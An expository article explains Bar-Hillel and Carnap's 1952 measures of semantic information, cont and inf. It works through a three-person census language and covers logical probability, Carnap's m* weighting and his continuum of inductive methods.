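# Bar-Hillel and Carnap's Measure of Semantic Information and the Logical Probability of Hypotheses

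## What did Bar-Hillel and Carnap set out to measure?

Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure of semantic information expresses how much a sentence says as a number. To calculate its simplest form, one lists the possible states of the world, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of the states that the sentence rules out. A sentence that rules out nothing scores zero. The weights are logical probabilities, so a hypothesis carries more information the lower its logical probability is. These probabilities depend on the language used to describe the world, not on observations.

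In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked this idea out for a small artificial language. Carnap (1891–1970) was a leader of logical empiricism, a movement that tried to bring philosophy close to logic and the sciences. Bar-Hillel (1915–1975) was a philosopher, linguist and pioneer of machine translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), theirs was the first detailed theory of semantic information.

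A "hypothesis" here is any declarative sentence whose information or probability is in question, whether or not a scientist would want to test it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel speak of a hypothesis h and evidence e, and elsewhere of a message and the knowledge a person already has, but they say these labels are only a teaching aid. Both h and e stand for sentences of the language, and any sentence can be used as either.

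### Communication theory and meaning

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a mathematical theory of communication. In this theory, a rare message carries more information than a common one, whatever either of them means, and the central quantity, entropy, is the average information per message from a source. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, the mathematician Warren Weaver concluded that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. But he also thought the engineering theory might still bear on questions of meaning.

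Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted a theory of communication that leaves meaning out, but they objected that people who had officially left it out went on to draw conclusions about meaning anyway. They name no one who did this. Their closest example comes late in the report, where they object that communication theorists call the same formula "entropy", "uncertainty", "choice" and, most confusingly, "information", without really trying to distinguish the terms. A reader who sees a formula called "information" can easily assume that it measures what somebody learns from a message.

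Others had also wanted a theory of information that included meaning. In 1948 Donald MacKay had conceived one that was to cover both communication, in which a representation is copied from one mind to another, and science, in which new representations are formed. Jean Ville, in a 1949 talk in Paris, had treated information as a semantic notion and arrived at functions that Carnap and Bar-Hillel recognised as close to some of their own. But they could add a worked-out logic of probability to build on. Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability*, published in 1950, was a long treatment of inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion that it does not prove. Their report draws on that book for most of its theorems, and they describe their theory as "nothing more than a certain ramification" of it.

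Bar-Hillel came to the University of Chicago in 1950 to work with Carnap, whose diary records that the two spent an afternoon on logical and grammatical forms on October 24 (*Tagebuch 05. I. 1950*). On December 23, 1951, Carnap worked on an outline called "Amount of information" and dictated it in English onto a wire recorder for Bar-Hillel (*Tagebuch 20. XII. 1951*). He continued the work on Christmas Eve. By March 2, 1952, he was working on a text of Bar-Hillel's titled "Information", which the diary's editors connect with the report and the papers that followed it. Carnap seems to have sketched the theory and Bar-Hillel to have written it up, but the entries are too short to be sure.

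MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics published the report on October 27, 1952, as Technical Report 247. The US Army, Navy and Air Force jointly supported the research, with some help from the Rockefeller Foundation. A paper by the two men had been on the programme of a London symposium on communication theory that September, where MacKay discussed it and Bar-Hillel replied. *Semantic Information* (Bar-Hillel and Carnap, 1953), the version for philosophers, followed in August 1953. It presented the theory in eleven pages of *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, this time with Bar-Hillel's name first. Bar-Hillel reprinted the full report in a 1964 collection, where it fills pages 221 to 274, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Rudolf Carnap*. Later writers use the reprint's page numbers, which is why they cite page 229 of a report about fifty pages long.

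### What a sentence says, and how much

Carnap and Bar-Hillel first distinguish what a sentence says, which they call its "information" or "content", from how much it says, which they call its "amount of information". Ordinary speech does not separate the two. The amount is a number, while the information is a set that can overlap with or contain another set. This fits the way people call one statement more inclusive than another.

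Bar-Hillel and Carnap follow the procedure Carnap called explication. They start with a vague everyday notion, write down conditions that any exact replacement must meet, and then look for a definition that meets them. For information, their only condition is that the information in h includes the information in k exactly when h entails k, that is, when k is true in every possible state in which h is true. For example, the information in "the van was red and had no plates" includes the information in "the van was red". But neither "the van was red" nor "the bank closed at noon" entails the other, so we can't use inclusion alone to decide which contains more information. A numerical measure lets us compare any two sentences, but it can assign the same value to sentences that say quite different things, so we can't work out what information a sentence contains from the amount alone.

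Several kinds of collection would satisfy the condition. For instance, the information in a sentence could be all the sentences it entails. Carnap and Bar-Hillel considered this but chose the states that the sentence rules out (strictly, the negations of the descriptions of those states). They found this choice intuitively plausible and cited in its favour an old philosophical maxim, *omnis determinatio est negatio* (to determine something is to deny something), but they chose this collection mainly because it is easy to measure.

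Bar-Hillel and Carnap applied the theory only to declarative sentences, or to the propositions those sentences express, and did not think much was lost by this. Instead of speaking of the information in a string of letters or a sound wave, one can speak of the information in a sentence such as "this string of letters has been transmitted". Similarly, people call ideas and concepts true, as well as sentences, but those uses also seem reducible to the truth of sentences.

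### The ideal receiver

The information a sentence carries, the information a speaker intends to convey with it, and the information a listener gets from it may differ a good deal. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory is about what the sentence carries, either by itself or in addition to other sentences. They assign the speaker and the listener to pragmatics, the study of language as particular people use it. Weaver, by contrast, took the "semantic problem" of communication to be how closely the receiver's interpretation matches what the sender meant. On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's view, that is a pragmatic problem, because stating it requires mentioning a sender and a receiver.

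Bar-Hillel and Carnap also wanted a pragmatic account of information, which would cover what senders intend and receivers learn. They called this a matter of "paramount importance" and argued that the best way to reach it was to clarify the semantic notion first. To explain how one could lead to the other, they pointed to the theory of ideal gases, which is very useful although no actual gas is ideal and many are very far from it. Similarly, one can imagine an ideal receiver who has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and, given any set of factual sentences, knows at once everything that follows from them. The semantic information in a sentence is what this receiver would get from it.

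Suppose the ideal receiver knows that Anna or Ben has the key, and then hears that Anna does not have it. The receiver then also knows that Ben has it, so a later announcement that he does would add nothing. Most human listeners would draw the same conclusion, but with forty premises instead of one they would not, and the later announcement could be news to them. This is the difference between semantic information and what Carnap and Bar-Hillel call psychological information for a given person. They acknowledge that their measure will give zero in cases where a person learns a lot.

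The comparison with gases is imperfect. Physicists know under what conditions a real gas behaves almost ideally and how to correct for the difference when it does not, but the 1952 report has no such correction for a listener with a limited memory or a slow grasp of logic. Bar-Hillel and Carnap offer the semantic theory as a first approximation to a pragmatic theory that nobody had yet written. They warn that the ideal receiver is an informal illustration and plays no part in the definitions or proofs.

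### A census of three people

To count possible states, one needs a language in which the possibilities are definite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel use languages that contain names for a finite number of individuals, a finite number of basic properties that each individual either has or lacks, and the words "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if". Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c. The census records only whether each person is male or female and young or old, where "female" means "not male" and "old" means "not young".

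This language has six atomic sentences, its simplest: "a is male", "b is male", "c is male", and the same three with "young". The two properties divide people into four kinds: young males, old males, young females and old females. A state-description is a sentence that specifies the kind of every inhabitant. It is the most complete description of the community that the language allows without contradiction. Each of the three inhabitants can be any of the four kinds, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 state-descriptions. The total is also 2⁶ = 64 because each state-description settles whether each of the six atomic sentences is true or false.

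In general, n properties and k individuals give 2ⁿᵏ states. Adding a fourth inhabitant to the census raises the number to 2⁸ = 256, and adding a third property for the original three people raises it to 2⁹ = 512. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which doesn't depend on the number of individuals and would yield 16 states for the census. That formula counts the ways the four kinds can be present or absent in a community, but a state-description must also specify which kind each individual belongs to.

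The range of a sentence is the set of state-descriptions in which it is true. "a is female" leaves two kinds open for a and all four for b and for c, so its range has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 members. "a is a young male and b is a young female" leaves only c's kind open, so its range has 4 members. Carnap and Bar-Hillel also construct a sentence to convey as little information as possible, "a is male or young, or b is female or young, or c is female or old". It is false only in the state where a is an old female, b an old male and c a young male.

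| Sentence | States in its range | States it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| a is a young male and b is a young female | 4 | 60 |
| a is female | 32 | 32 |
| a is male or young, or b is female or young, or c is female or old | 63 | 1 |
| a is male or a is not male | 64 | 0 |
| a is male and a is not male | 0 | 64 |

The last two rows are a tautology, which is true in every possible state, and a contradiction, which is true in none. A sentence that is neither is true in some states and false in others. We can also use ranges to check whether one sentence entails another, or "L-implies" it, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel write. A sentence h entails a sentence k when every state in the range of h is also in the range of k. For example, "a is a young male and b is a young female" entails "a is male", because a is male in all four states in its range.

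The census language can express little, and Bar-Hillel and Carnap warned that their results would be of only restricted value for a language rich enough for science. They kept to simple languages partly for ease of presentation and partly because inductive logic had not yet advanced much further. The census language has no words for "all" or "some", though it hardly needs them with so few people. "Exactly one inhabitant is male" becomes a long sentence that goes through the three cases one by one. The language cannot express measurable quantities, such as length or mass, or relations between two people, such as one being the other's sister. The basic properties must also be logically independent of each other. If the census asked about being male and being a father, some of the 64 descriptions would be impossible, and the count would be wrong.

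Counting states treats them all as equal, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted to allow unequal weights. They give each state a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and define the logical probability of a sentence, m(h), as the total weight of the states in its range. With equal weights, "a is female" has probability 32/64, or 1/2, and "a is a young male and b is a young female" has 4/64, or 1/16. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but not the one they preferred for science. Logical probability does not depend on observed frequency. Even if nine in ten people in the region are women, the logical probability of "a is female" is still 1/2, because it is assigned before any evidence is considered. The survey would matter only later, in working out how probable the sentence is given the survey's findings. Carnap and Bar-Hillel go on to define two measures from m(h), one equal to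 1 minus m(h) and the other to minus its logarithm to base 2.

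## How is the amount of information in a sentence calculated?

Carnap and Bar-Hillel use two numbers, cont and inf, to measure the set of states that a sentence rules out. Both rank sentences in the same order, but they are additive under different conditions. In the census of three people, equal weighting gives each of the 64 states a weight of 1/64, so we can calculate both numbers by counting states.

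### The content of a sentence

Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the content of a sentence h, written Cont(h), as the set of negated state-descriptions that h entails, one for each state h rules out. They call each of these negations a content-element.

The census sentence that is false in only one state is equivalent to a content-element. A content-element entails only tautologies and sentences equivalent to it, so only tautologies are weaker.

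Cont meets the requirement about entailment because h entails k exactly when h rules out every state that k rules out. Sentences that entail each other therefore have the same content, even if their wording differs. For example, "It is not true that a is old or b is male" has the same content as "a is young and b is female".

"h and k" rules out every state that h or k rules out, so its content is the contents of h and k combined. "h or k" rules out only the states that both h and k rule out, so its content is the part that their contents share. If h and k have no content in common, "h or k" rules out no states and is a tautology.

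The sentences "a is male" and "a is female or b is male" have no content in common. The first rules out the 32 states in which a is female, and the second rules out the 16 states in which a is male and b is female, so no state is ruled out by both. But "a is male" and "b is male" do overlap, because both rule out the 16 states in which a and b are female, so each entails "a is male or b is male".

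### Conditions on any amount

Before choosing a number, Carnap and Bar-Hillel set three requirements that any amount of information must meet in a finite language:

- A sentence never has a smaller amount than another sentence whose content it includes.
- A tautology has the amount zero.
- Every other sentence has an amount greater than zero.

They also restate these requirements in terms of entailment and tautology alone, for readers who do not accept their account of content.

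The third requirement can fail in an infinite language. Suppose the community had infinitely many inhabitants, each as likely to be male as female, independently of the rest. "At least one inhabitant is male" is not a tautology, because they could all be female. But the probability that they are all female is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 and so on, which shrinks to zero. The sentence therefore has a logical probability of 1, so its cont and inf would both be zero.

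Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe the three requirements as rather weak. Both the number of excluded states and the square of that number satisfy them. An obvious further condition is additivity, which says that the amount for two independent sentences together should be the sum of their separate amounts. They did not require this because it was not yet clear what "independent" should mean. Nor did they require that the amount for "h and k" never exceed the sum of the amounts for h and k. The measure inf violates this condition, even though the condition seems harder to deny than additivity. The requirements guarantee only that the amount for "h and k" is at least as large as the amount for either h or k alone.

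### The content measure

The first measure, cont(h), is the total weight of the states that h rules out. Since all the weights add up to 1,

cont(h) = 1 − m(h).

"a is female" rules out 32 of the 64 states, so its cont is 1/2. "a is a young male and b is a young female" rules out 60, so its cont is 60/64, or 15/16. The denial of a single state rules out only that state and has a cont of 1/64, the lowest of any sentence in this language except a tautology. A complete state-description rules out every state but one, so its cont is 63/64.

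When all states have equal weight, only the atomic sentences that occur in a sentence matter, so one rarely has to go through all the states. "a is male or b is young" contains two atomic sentences, which can be true or false in four combinations. It is true in three of the four, so its logical probability is 3/4 and its cont is 1/4. The calculation would be just as short for a community of twenty people, although that language has 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion. Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe a routine that works for any sentence in their languages. One rewrites the sentence as a list of mutually exclusive cases joined by "or", each specifying the truth or falsity of the same atomic sentences, and counts the cases.

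The cont of a negation is what is left over from 1, so cont(not h) = 1 − cont(h). For two sentences together,

cont(h and k) = cont(h) + cont(k) − cont(h or k).

We subtract the last term because the sum double-counts the states that both sentences rule out. So cont(h and k) never exceeds cont(h) + cont(k), and it equals that sum exactly when "h or k" is a tautology. For instance, "a is male" has a cont of 1/2 and "a is female or b is male" has a cont of 1/4. Together they imply that a and b are both male, which rules out 48 of the 64 states, or 3/4.

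The cont of two sentences together equals the sum of their separate conts only if no possible world makes both sentences false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead gives the condition that no possible world makes both true. "a is a young male" and "a is an old male" meet that condition, and each has a cont of 3/4. But together they form a contradiction, whose cont is 1, not 3/2.

### Independent facts

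Suppose the ideal receiver starts with no knowledge of the community and then hears six messages: "a is male", "b is male", "c is male", "a is young", "b is young" and "c is young". Each message answers one open question, and with equal weights, no message changes the probability of another.

The first message rules out 32 of the 64 states. The second would also rule out 32 if it came alone, but the first has already ruled out 16 of those, so it adds only 16. Each later message also adds half as much as the one before, so the six messages add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 of the states. If the census had twenty independent questions, the twentieth answer would add less than a millionth of the states.

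Carnap and Bar-Hillel did not find this entirely plausible. Hearing that a is male does not seem to halve the information in the sentence "b is male". Under cont the amount has to shrink, because each state can be ruled out only once and the total cannot exceed 1. If three independent facts each added 1/2, the total would be 3/2.

They therefore turned the intuition into a requirement for a second measure: if h and k are inductively independent, so that m(h and k) = m(h) × m(k), the amount for "h and k" should be the sum of the two amounts. To fix the unit, they also decided that each basic sentence, meaning an atomic sentence or its negation, should count 1. The formula then follows in a few steps:

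1. Take n inductively independent basic sentences. Each counts 1, so together they must count n.
2. Each has a logical probability of 1/2. Since they are independent, the probability that they are all true is m = (1/2)ⁿ.
3. Therefore 1/m = 2ⁿ, and n is the base-2 logarithm of 1/m.

The argument covers only strings of independent basic sentences. Carnap and Bar-Hillel then extended the formula to all sentences by definition:

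inf(h) = log (1/m(h)) = −log m(h),

with logarithms to base 2 throughout. The unit is the bit. Each of the six messages now adds 1 bit, and a complete state-description carries 6.

Inf satisfies the three original requirements as well as the new one. It is additive for h and k exactly when they are inductively independent, meaning that m(h and k) = m(h) × m(k). Since a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, −log m(h and k) is then the sum of −log m(h) and −log m(k).

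| Sentence | States it rules out | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is male or a is not male | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The denial of one state | 1 | 1/64 | 0.023 |
| a is male or b is young | 16 | 1/4 | 0.415 |
| a is female | 32 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a is male and b is male | 48 | 3/4 | 2 |
| a is a young male and b is a young female | 60 | 15/16 | 4 |
| A complete state-description | 63 | 63/64 | 6 |

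Both measures rise as m(h) falls, so they rank sentences in the same order, but the gaps between sentences differ. Inf quadruples from "a is female" to the description of a and b, while cont less than doubles. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) makes the same comparison between 1 − p and log(1/p) for a probability p, and stresses that converting one to the other is highly nonlinear, unlike converting feet to metres. The difference between a basic sentence's scores, 1/2 on cont and 1 on inf, matters little because it depends only on the choice of unit. But no choice of unit would make the two measures agree on how much a second message adds to a first.

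Inf is less convenient to calculate with than cont. To get the cont of a sentence's negation, we subtract the sentence's cont from 1. To get the inf of the negation, we first have to recover m(h) from inf(h), and then calculate inf(not h) = −log(1 − m(h)). The state-description carries 6 bits and its negation carries 0.023, and it is hard to see at a glance how these two numbers are related.

### Two sentences of one bit that make six

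A more serious difficulty is that two sentences together can have a larger inf than the sum of their separate inf values. Carnap and Bar-Hillel illustrate this with a language that has six basic properties, so an individual a can be any of 2⁶ = 64 kinds. They number the kinds so that the 32 with the first property come first.

Let h be "a has the first property", which means that a belongs to one of kinds 1 to 32. Let k be "a belongs either to kind 1 or to one of kinds 34 to 64", which also covers 32 kinds. Each sentence has a logical probability of 1/2 and therefore carries 1 bit. But h and k are both true only if a belongs to kind 1, so their conjunction has a logical probability of 1/64 and carries 6 bits, three times the sum of their separate amounts.

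Carnap and Bar-Hillel argue that this is less strange than it looks. Either sentence alone leaves 32 kinds open, but adding k to h leaves only one, which makes our information "completely specific". Going from 32 possibilities to one takes five halvings, so k adds 5 bits to h. On its own, k halves the 64 possibilities only once, so it carries 1 bit. The cont of the two sentences together is 63/64, just under the sum of their separate values, 1/2 and 1/2, because kind 33 is the only one that both rule out.

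The inf of two sentences together exceeds the sum of their separate inf values when each makes the other less probable, so that m(h and k) is smaller than m(h) × m(k). In the example, h lowers the probability of k from 1/2 to 1/32. The inf of both together is less than the sum when each makes the other more probable. In the extreme case, one sentence entails the other, and the entailed sentence adds no information.

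Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought inf's condition for additivity was probably closer to common sense than cont's. But they also found it highly intuitive that two sentences together should never carry more information than the sum of their separate amounts, and only cont guarantees this.

### Sixty-four exclusions

In another of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's examples, each message the receiver gets about the census community rules out a different one of the 64 states. After n messages, 64 − n states are still open, so cont is n/64 and inf is 6 − log(64 − n).

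| Messages received | States still open | cont so far | inf so far | cont added by the last message | inf added by the last message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 1/64 | 0.023 | 1/64 | 0.023 |
| 32 | 32 | 32/64 | 1 | 1/64 | 0.044 |
| 48 | 16 | 48/64 | 2 | 1/64 | 0.087 |
| 56 | 8 | 56/64 | 3 | 1/64 | 0.170 |
| 60 | 4 | 60/64 | 4 | 1/64 | 0.322 |
| 61 | 3 | 61/64 | 4.415 | 1/64 | 0.415 |
| 62 | 2 | 62/64 | 5 | 1/64 | 0.585 |
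| 63 | 1 | 63/64 | 6 | 1/64 | 1 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 1/64 | infinite |

Cont grows by the same amount with every message. Inf grows slowly at first and then steeply, and the 63rd message adds as much as the first 32 combined. The 64th message contradicts the other 63 taken together, so the inf of all 64 combined is infinite.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel explain the steep rise by the messages' different positions in the series. After sixty messages, four states are still possible. The next message reduces them to three, the one after that to two, and the 63rd identifies the actual state. It seems reasonable to count a step from two possibilities to one as larger than a step from 64 to 63. But if we only want to know how many states the receiver has eliminated, each message contributes equally, and cont is the right measure.

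The 63 exclusions tell the receiver as much as the six independent facts, since both leave a single state open, so the totals are the same, 63/64 for cont and 6 bits for inf. Each of the six facts adds the same amount to inf but less to cont than the one before, while each exclusion adds the same amount to cont but more to inf than the one before. The exclusions are also a milder case of sentences having a larger inf together than the sum of their separate values. Each exclusion by itself carries about 0.023 bits, which adds up to only about 1.4 bits for all 63, but together they carry 6 bits.

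### What a sentence adds to the evidence

The amount that a sentence adds depends on what the receiver already knows. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the relative information of h given e as the amount for "h and e" minus the amount for e alone. This gives

cont(h/e) = m(e) − m(h and e),

inf(h/e) = log m(e) − log m(h and e).

Neither can be negative, because "h and e" entails e and so carries at least as much information. Both are zero when e entails h. The two formulas differ only in that the one for inf uses logarithms. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought this was perhaps the simplest and most striking way to show how cont and inf are related.

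The second formula leads directly to a theorem about the degree of confirmation c(h,e), the logical probability of h given e. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so

inf(h/e) = log [m(e) / m(h and e)] = −log [m(h and e) / m(e)] = −log c(h,e).

The number of bits h adds to e depends only on the probability of h given e, not on how much information e itself contains. If e makes h certain, h adds nothing. If e gives h a probability of 1/2, h adds 1 bit, and at 1/8 it adds 3 bits.

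For cont we do need to know this. Since m(h and e) = m(e) × c(h,e),

cont(h/e) = m(e) × (1 − c(h,e)).

The first factor, m(e), is the total weight of the possibilities that e leaves open. The second is the share of those possibilities that h rules out. If we compare hypotheses on the same evidence, m(e) stays the same, and both measures assign more information to the less probable hypothesis. But if the evidence changes, one measure can rise while the other falls.

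Suppose two people learn that b is male. The first knows only that a is male. That leaves 32 of the 64 states possible, and learning that b is male rules out 16 of them, so it adds 16/64, or 1/4, by cont and 1 bit by inf. The second person knows that a is a young male and that b is not a young male. That leaves one possible kind for a, three for b and four for c, which makes 12 states. Learning that b is male rules out the 8 in which b is female. Its probability was 1/3 for the second person, compared with 1/2 for the first, so it adds more by inf, about 1.58 bits. But by cont it adds only 8/64, or 1/8, half as much as for the first person.

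Carnap and Bar-Hillel give a longer example using the weights they preferred for science, under which observed cases raise the probability of similar ones. The evidence e records whether each of ten individuals has a certain property, and the hypothesis h is that an eleventh has it.

| Individuals in e with the property | m(e) | c(h,e) | inf(h/e), in bits | cont(h/e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09091 | 0.083 | 3.585 | 0.08333 |
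| 2 | 0.00202 | 0.250 | 2.000 | 0.00152 |
| 5 | 0.00036 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.00018 |
| 6 | 0.00043 | 0.583 | 0.778 | 0.00018 |
| 8 | 0.00202 | 0.750 | 0.415 | 0.00051 |
| 10 | 0.09091 | 0.917 | 0.126 | 0.00758 |

The more individuals in the evidence have the property, the more probable the hypothesis becomes and the fewer bits it adds. Cont(h/e) also falls at first, but it is lowest when five or six individuals have the property, and then it rises. When all ten have it, the hypothesis is what one would expect, yet cont(h/e) is 42 times as high as when five have it.

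The factor m(e) causes this. Under these weights, a list on which all ten individuals are alike is initially much more probable than any particular mixed list. A mixed list therefore rules out nearly everything by itself and leaves very little for h to rule out. A uniform list leaves about 9 percent of the total weight open, so h can rule out more even though it is nearly certain. This makes cont(h/e) a poor guide to how surprising a result would be to people with different evidence, and inf(h/e) seems better for that.

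The content that h adds to e equals the content of "if e then h", or cont(h/e) = cont(if e then h). The sentence "if e then h" is false only when e is true and h is false, and these are exactly the states that h rules out among those that e leaves open. For someone who knows that a is male, "a is young" adds 1/4, and "if a is male then a is young" also has a cont of 1/4. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought this equality highly plausible, because an ideal receiver who knows e and hears "if e then h" immediately concludes h.

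Under inf, what h adds to e is not the information in the logician's "if e then h". The logician's "if a is male then a is young" has an inf of 0.415 bits, while "a is young" adds 1 bit to "a is male". But people do not always use "if" as logicians do. According to the philosopher Ernest Adams, the probability of an ordinary "if e then h" is the probability of h given e. *Information, Confirmation, and Conditionals* (Milne, 2014) showed that, on this account, what h adds to e under inf is the information in the ordinary conditional. Inf therefore matches Adams's conditional, as cont matches the logician's.

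### A conflict of intuitions

It seems that the amounts of information in two sentences should add up when the sentences share no content, and also when they are inductively independent. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that no measure could satisfy all these intuitions. To see why, let h be "a is male" and k be "b is male", and suppose some measure adds up in both cases.

1. h and k are inductively independent, so k must add its full amount to h.
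2. "h and k" is equivalent to h together with "if h then k" in the logician's sense. These two share no content, so what k adds to h must equal the amount in "if h then k".
3. k by itself is equivalent to "h or k" together with "if h then k". These share no content either, so the amount in k must be the sum of the amounts in those two sentences.

The first two steps imply that k and "if h then k" contain the same amount of information. The third then implies that "h or k" contains none. But "a is male or b is male" is not a tautology, so it must contain more than zero information.

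Cont is not additive for inductively independent sentences, and inf is not additive for sentences that share no content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proposed that "amount of semantic information" covers at least two concepts, rather than deciding that one of the intuitions was simply mistaken. In their view, cont makes one concept exact and inf the other. But they did not say which everyday uses of the phrase belong to which concept, so a user of the theory has to decide based on the problem at hand.

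Sixty years later, in *Probability as a Measure of Information Added*, Milne (2012) started from comparisons instead of numbers, asking when one proposition adds more information than another to a body of propositions. Milne considered how such comparisons should behave for conjunctions and negations, and also arrived at two incompatible notions of added information. These may not be the two that Carnap and Bar-Hillel had in mind, but the result suggests that the conflict does not arise only from trying to assign numbers to information.

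## Where do the logical probabilities come from?

Carnap and Bar-Hillel set conditions that any weighting of the possible states must meet, and many weightings meet them. The definitions of cont and inf stay the same whichever weighting we choose, but a sentence's score can change a good deal.

### Treating individuals and properties alike

Besides being positive and adding up to 1, the weights must satisfy three symmetry conditions. Each requires two states to have equal weight if a certain exchange turns one into the other:

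- **Individuals.** The state in which a and b are young males and c is an old female has the same weight as the state in which b and c are young males and a is an old female.
- **Properties.** If we exchange "male" and "young", an old male (male but not young) becomes a young female (young but not male). A community of three old males therefore has the same weight as a community of three young females.
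- **A property and its negation.** If we exchange "male" and "female", three young males become three young females, so these two communities also have the same weight.

The condition on negations determines the probability of every basic sentence. "a is male" and "a is female" must be equally probable, and exactly one of them is true, so each has probability 1/2.

Carnap thought the condition on individuals was hard to dispute. Suppose we know only that a and b are male. People may disagree about the probability that c is male, but nobody has a reason to give a different answer for d, because the evidence mentions neither c nor d. A valid deductive argument about a and b likewise stays valid if we replace them with c and d. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the British philosopher W. E. Johnson had introduced this condition in 1924, and Carnap had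 read the passage and forgotten it. Carnap later limited the condition to names that "have the same logical nature", which excludes names that mark positions in an order.

Two more conditions require that sentences with no basic property in common be inductively independent, and that the probability of a sentence not depend on how many individuals there are besides the ones it mentions.

### Equal weights and the hundred successes

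Equal weighting looks natural because, before any experience, we seem to have no reason to think one state less probable than another. Carnap believed that Ludwig Wittgenstein defined probability this way in the *Tractatus*.

But if we learn that a and b are male, 16 states remain, and c is male in 8 of them, so the probability that c is male stays at 1/2.

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap gives a more extreme case, with 101 individuals and a single property. The first hundred are all found to have it. Two states fit this evidence, one in which the last individual has the property and one in which it does not, and they have equal weight. So the probability that the next individual has the property is 1/2 after a hundred successes, just as it is after fifty or none. Someone who reasoned like this would never let past experience influence their expectations.

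For scientific purposes, Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore also require what they call instantial relevance, which means finding one individual with a property must make it more probable that another has it. Treating individuals alike guarantees only that an observed instance never makes the next one less probable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For problems in which experience matters little, Carnap and Bar-Hillel keep equal weights, which make the calculations easy.

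### Twenty structures

They prefer Carnap's weighting m*, which starts from structure-descriptions instead of states. A structure-description specifies how many individuals there are of each kind, but not which individuals they are. For example, "two young males and one old female" is a structure-description with three states, because the old female could be a, b or c.

The census has 20 structure-descriptions. Each gets a weight of 1/20, which m* then divides equally among the states that belong to it.

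| Structure | How many such structures | States in each | m* of each state | inf of each state-description, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three of the same kind | 4 | 1 | 1/20 | 4.32 |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 12 | 3 | 1/60 | 5.91 |
| Three different kinds | 4 | 6 | 1/120 | 6.91 |

Under equal weights, every state-description carries 6 bits. Under m*, the amount depends on how alike the people are. A state with three people of the same kind is six times as probable as a state with three people of different kinds, so it carries less information.

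This extra weight on uniform communities makes learning possible. If a and b are again male, the same 16 states remain, but they now have a total weight of 0.3. The eight in which c is male weigh 0.2, because they include two of the most uniform communities, one of three young males and one of three old males. The probability that c is male is therefore 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. Under m*, "c is male" adds 0.585 bits to the evidence, compared with 1 bit under equal weights. Measured by cont, it adds 0.1, compared with 0.125.

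Under m*, the messages "a is male", "b is male" and "c is male", heard in turn, add 1, 0.737 and 0.585 bits. Each message makes the next less surprising, whereas under equal weights the messages are inductively independent.

Carnap thought that only the consequences of m* could justify giving equal weight to the structures. He did not think it was enough that we have no reason to prefer one structure to another. This "principle of indifference" leads to contradictions when people apply it freely, and the structures are not logically alike anyway, since some have more member states than others. He did not think simplicity was a sufficient reason either.

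One of these consequences is a formula for the next case. Suppose we have observed s individuals, and s₁ of them have a certain property. Let k be the number of kinds in the language, and let w, the "width" of the property, be the number of those kinds that have it. Then the probability that the next individual has the property is

(s₁ + w) / (s + k).

The census has four kinds, two of them male, so after two males out of two observations the formula gives (2 + 2)/(2 + 4), or 2/3. Before any observation it gives w/k, which depends only on the language. As observations accumulate, its value approaches s₁/s, the observed frequency.

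The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2) for any property. But before any observation, that rule gives each of the four kinds in the census a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Carnap's formula gives each kind 1/4. The two formulas agree when the language has only one basic property.

In the census, m* breaks one of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's conditions, though they treat it as meeting all of them. "a and b are male" and "a and b are young" have no property in common, so they should be inductively independent. Each has a probability of 0.3 under m*, so their conjunction should have a probability of 0.09, but it has 0.1. Learning that a and b are both male therefore raises the probability that they are both young from 0.3 to 1/3. The discrepancy is small, but because of it, theorems that rely on this condition hold only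 approximately for m*, while they hold exactly for equal weights.

### A continuum of methods

In 1952, the year of the report on semantic information, Carnap also published *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*. It replaces the formula for the next case with a more general one,

(s₁ + λ × w/k) / (s + λ),

where λ (lambda) can be any positive number. The higher λ is, the more observations it takes to move the probability away from its starting value, w/k. Setting λ equal to k gives m*, and letting λ grow without limit gives equal weights. With λ at zero, the probability is simply the observed frequency. Carnap found that hardly acceptable, because after three successes out of three it makes a fourth certain.

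The table shows how λ affects the score of "c is male" after "a and b are male".

| λ | Probability that c is male | Bits added by "c is male" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.415 |
| 4 (m*) | 0.667 | 0.585 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.778 |
| 100 | 0.510 | 0.972 |
| No limit (equal weights) | 0.500 | 1 |

Two people could agree on the meaning of every word and on all the evidence, and still disagree about how much information "c is male" adds, because one expects the world to be more uniform than the other does. This is awkward for a measure of the information in the sentence itself. The three symmetry conditions do not resolve the disagreement, since every positive λ satisfies them.

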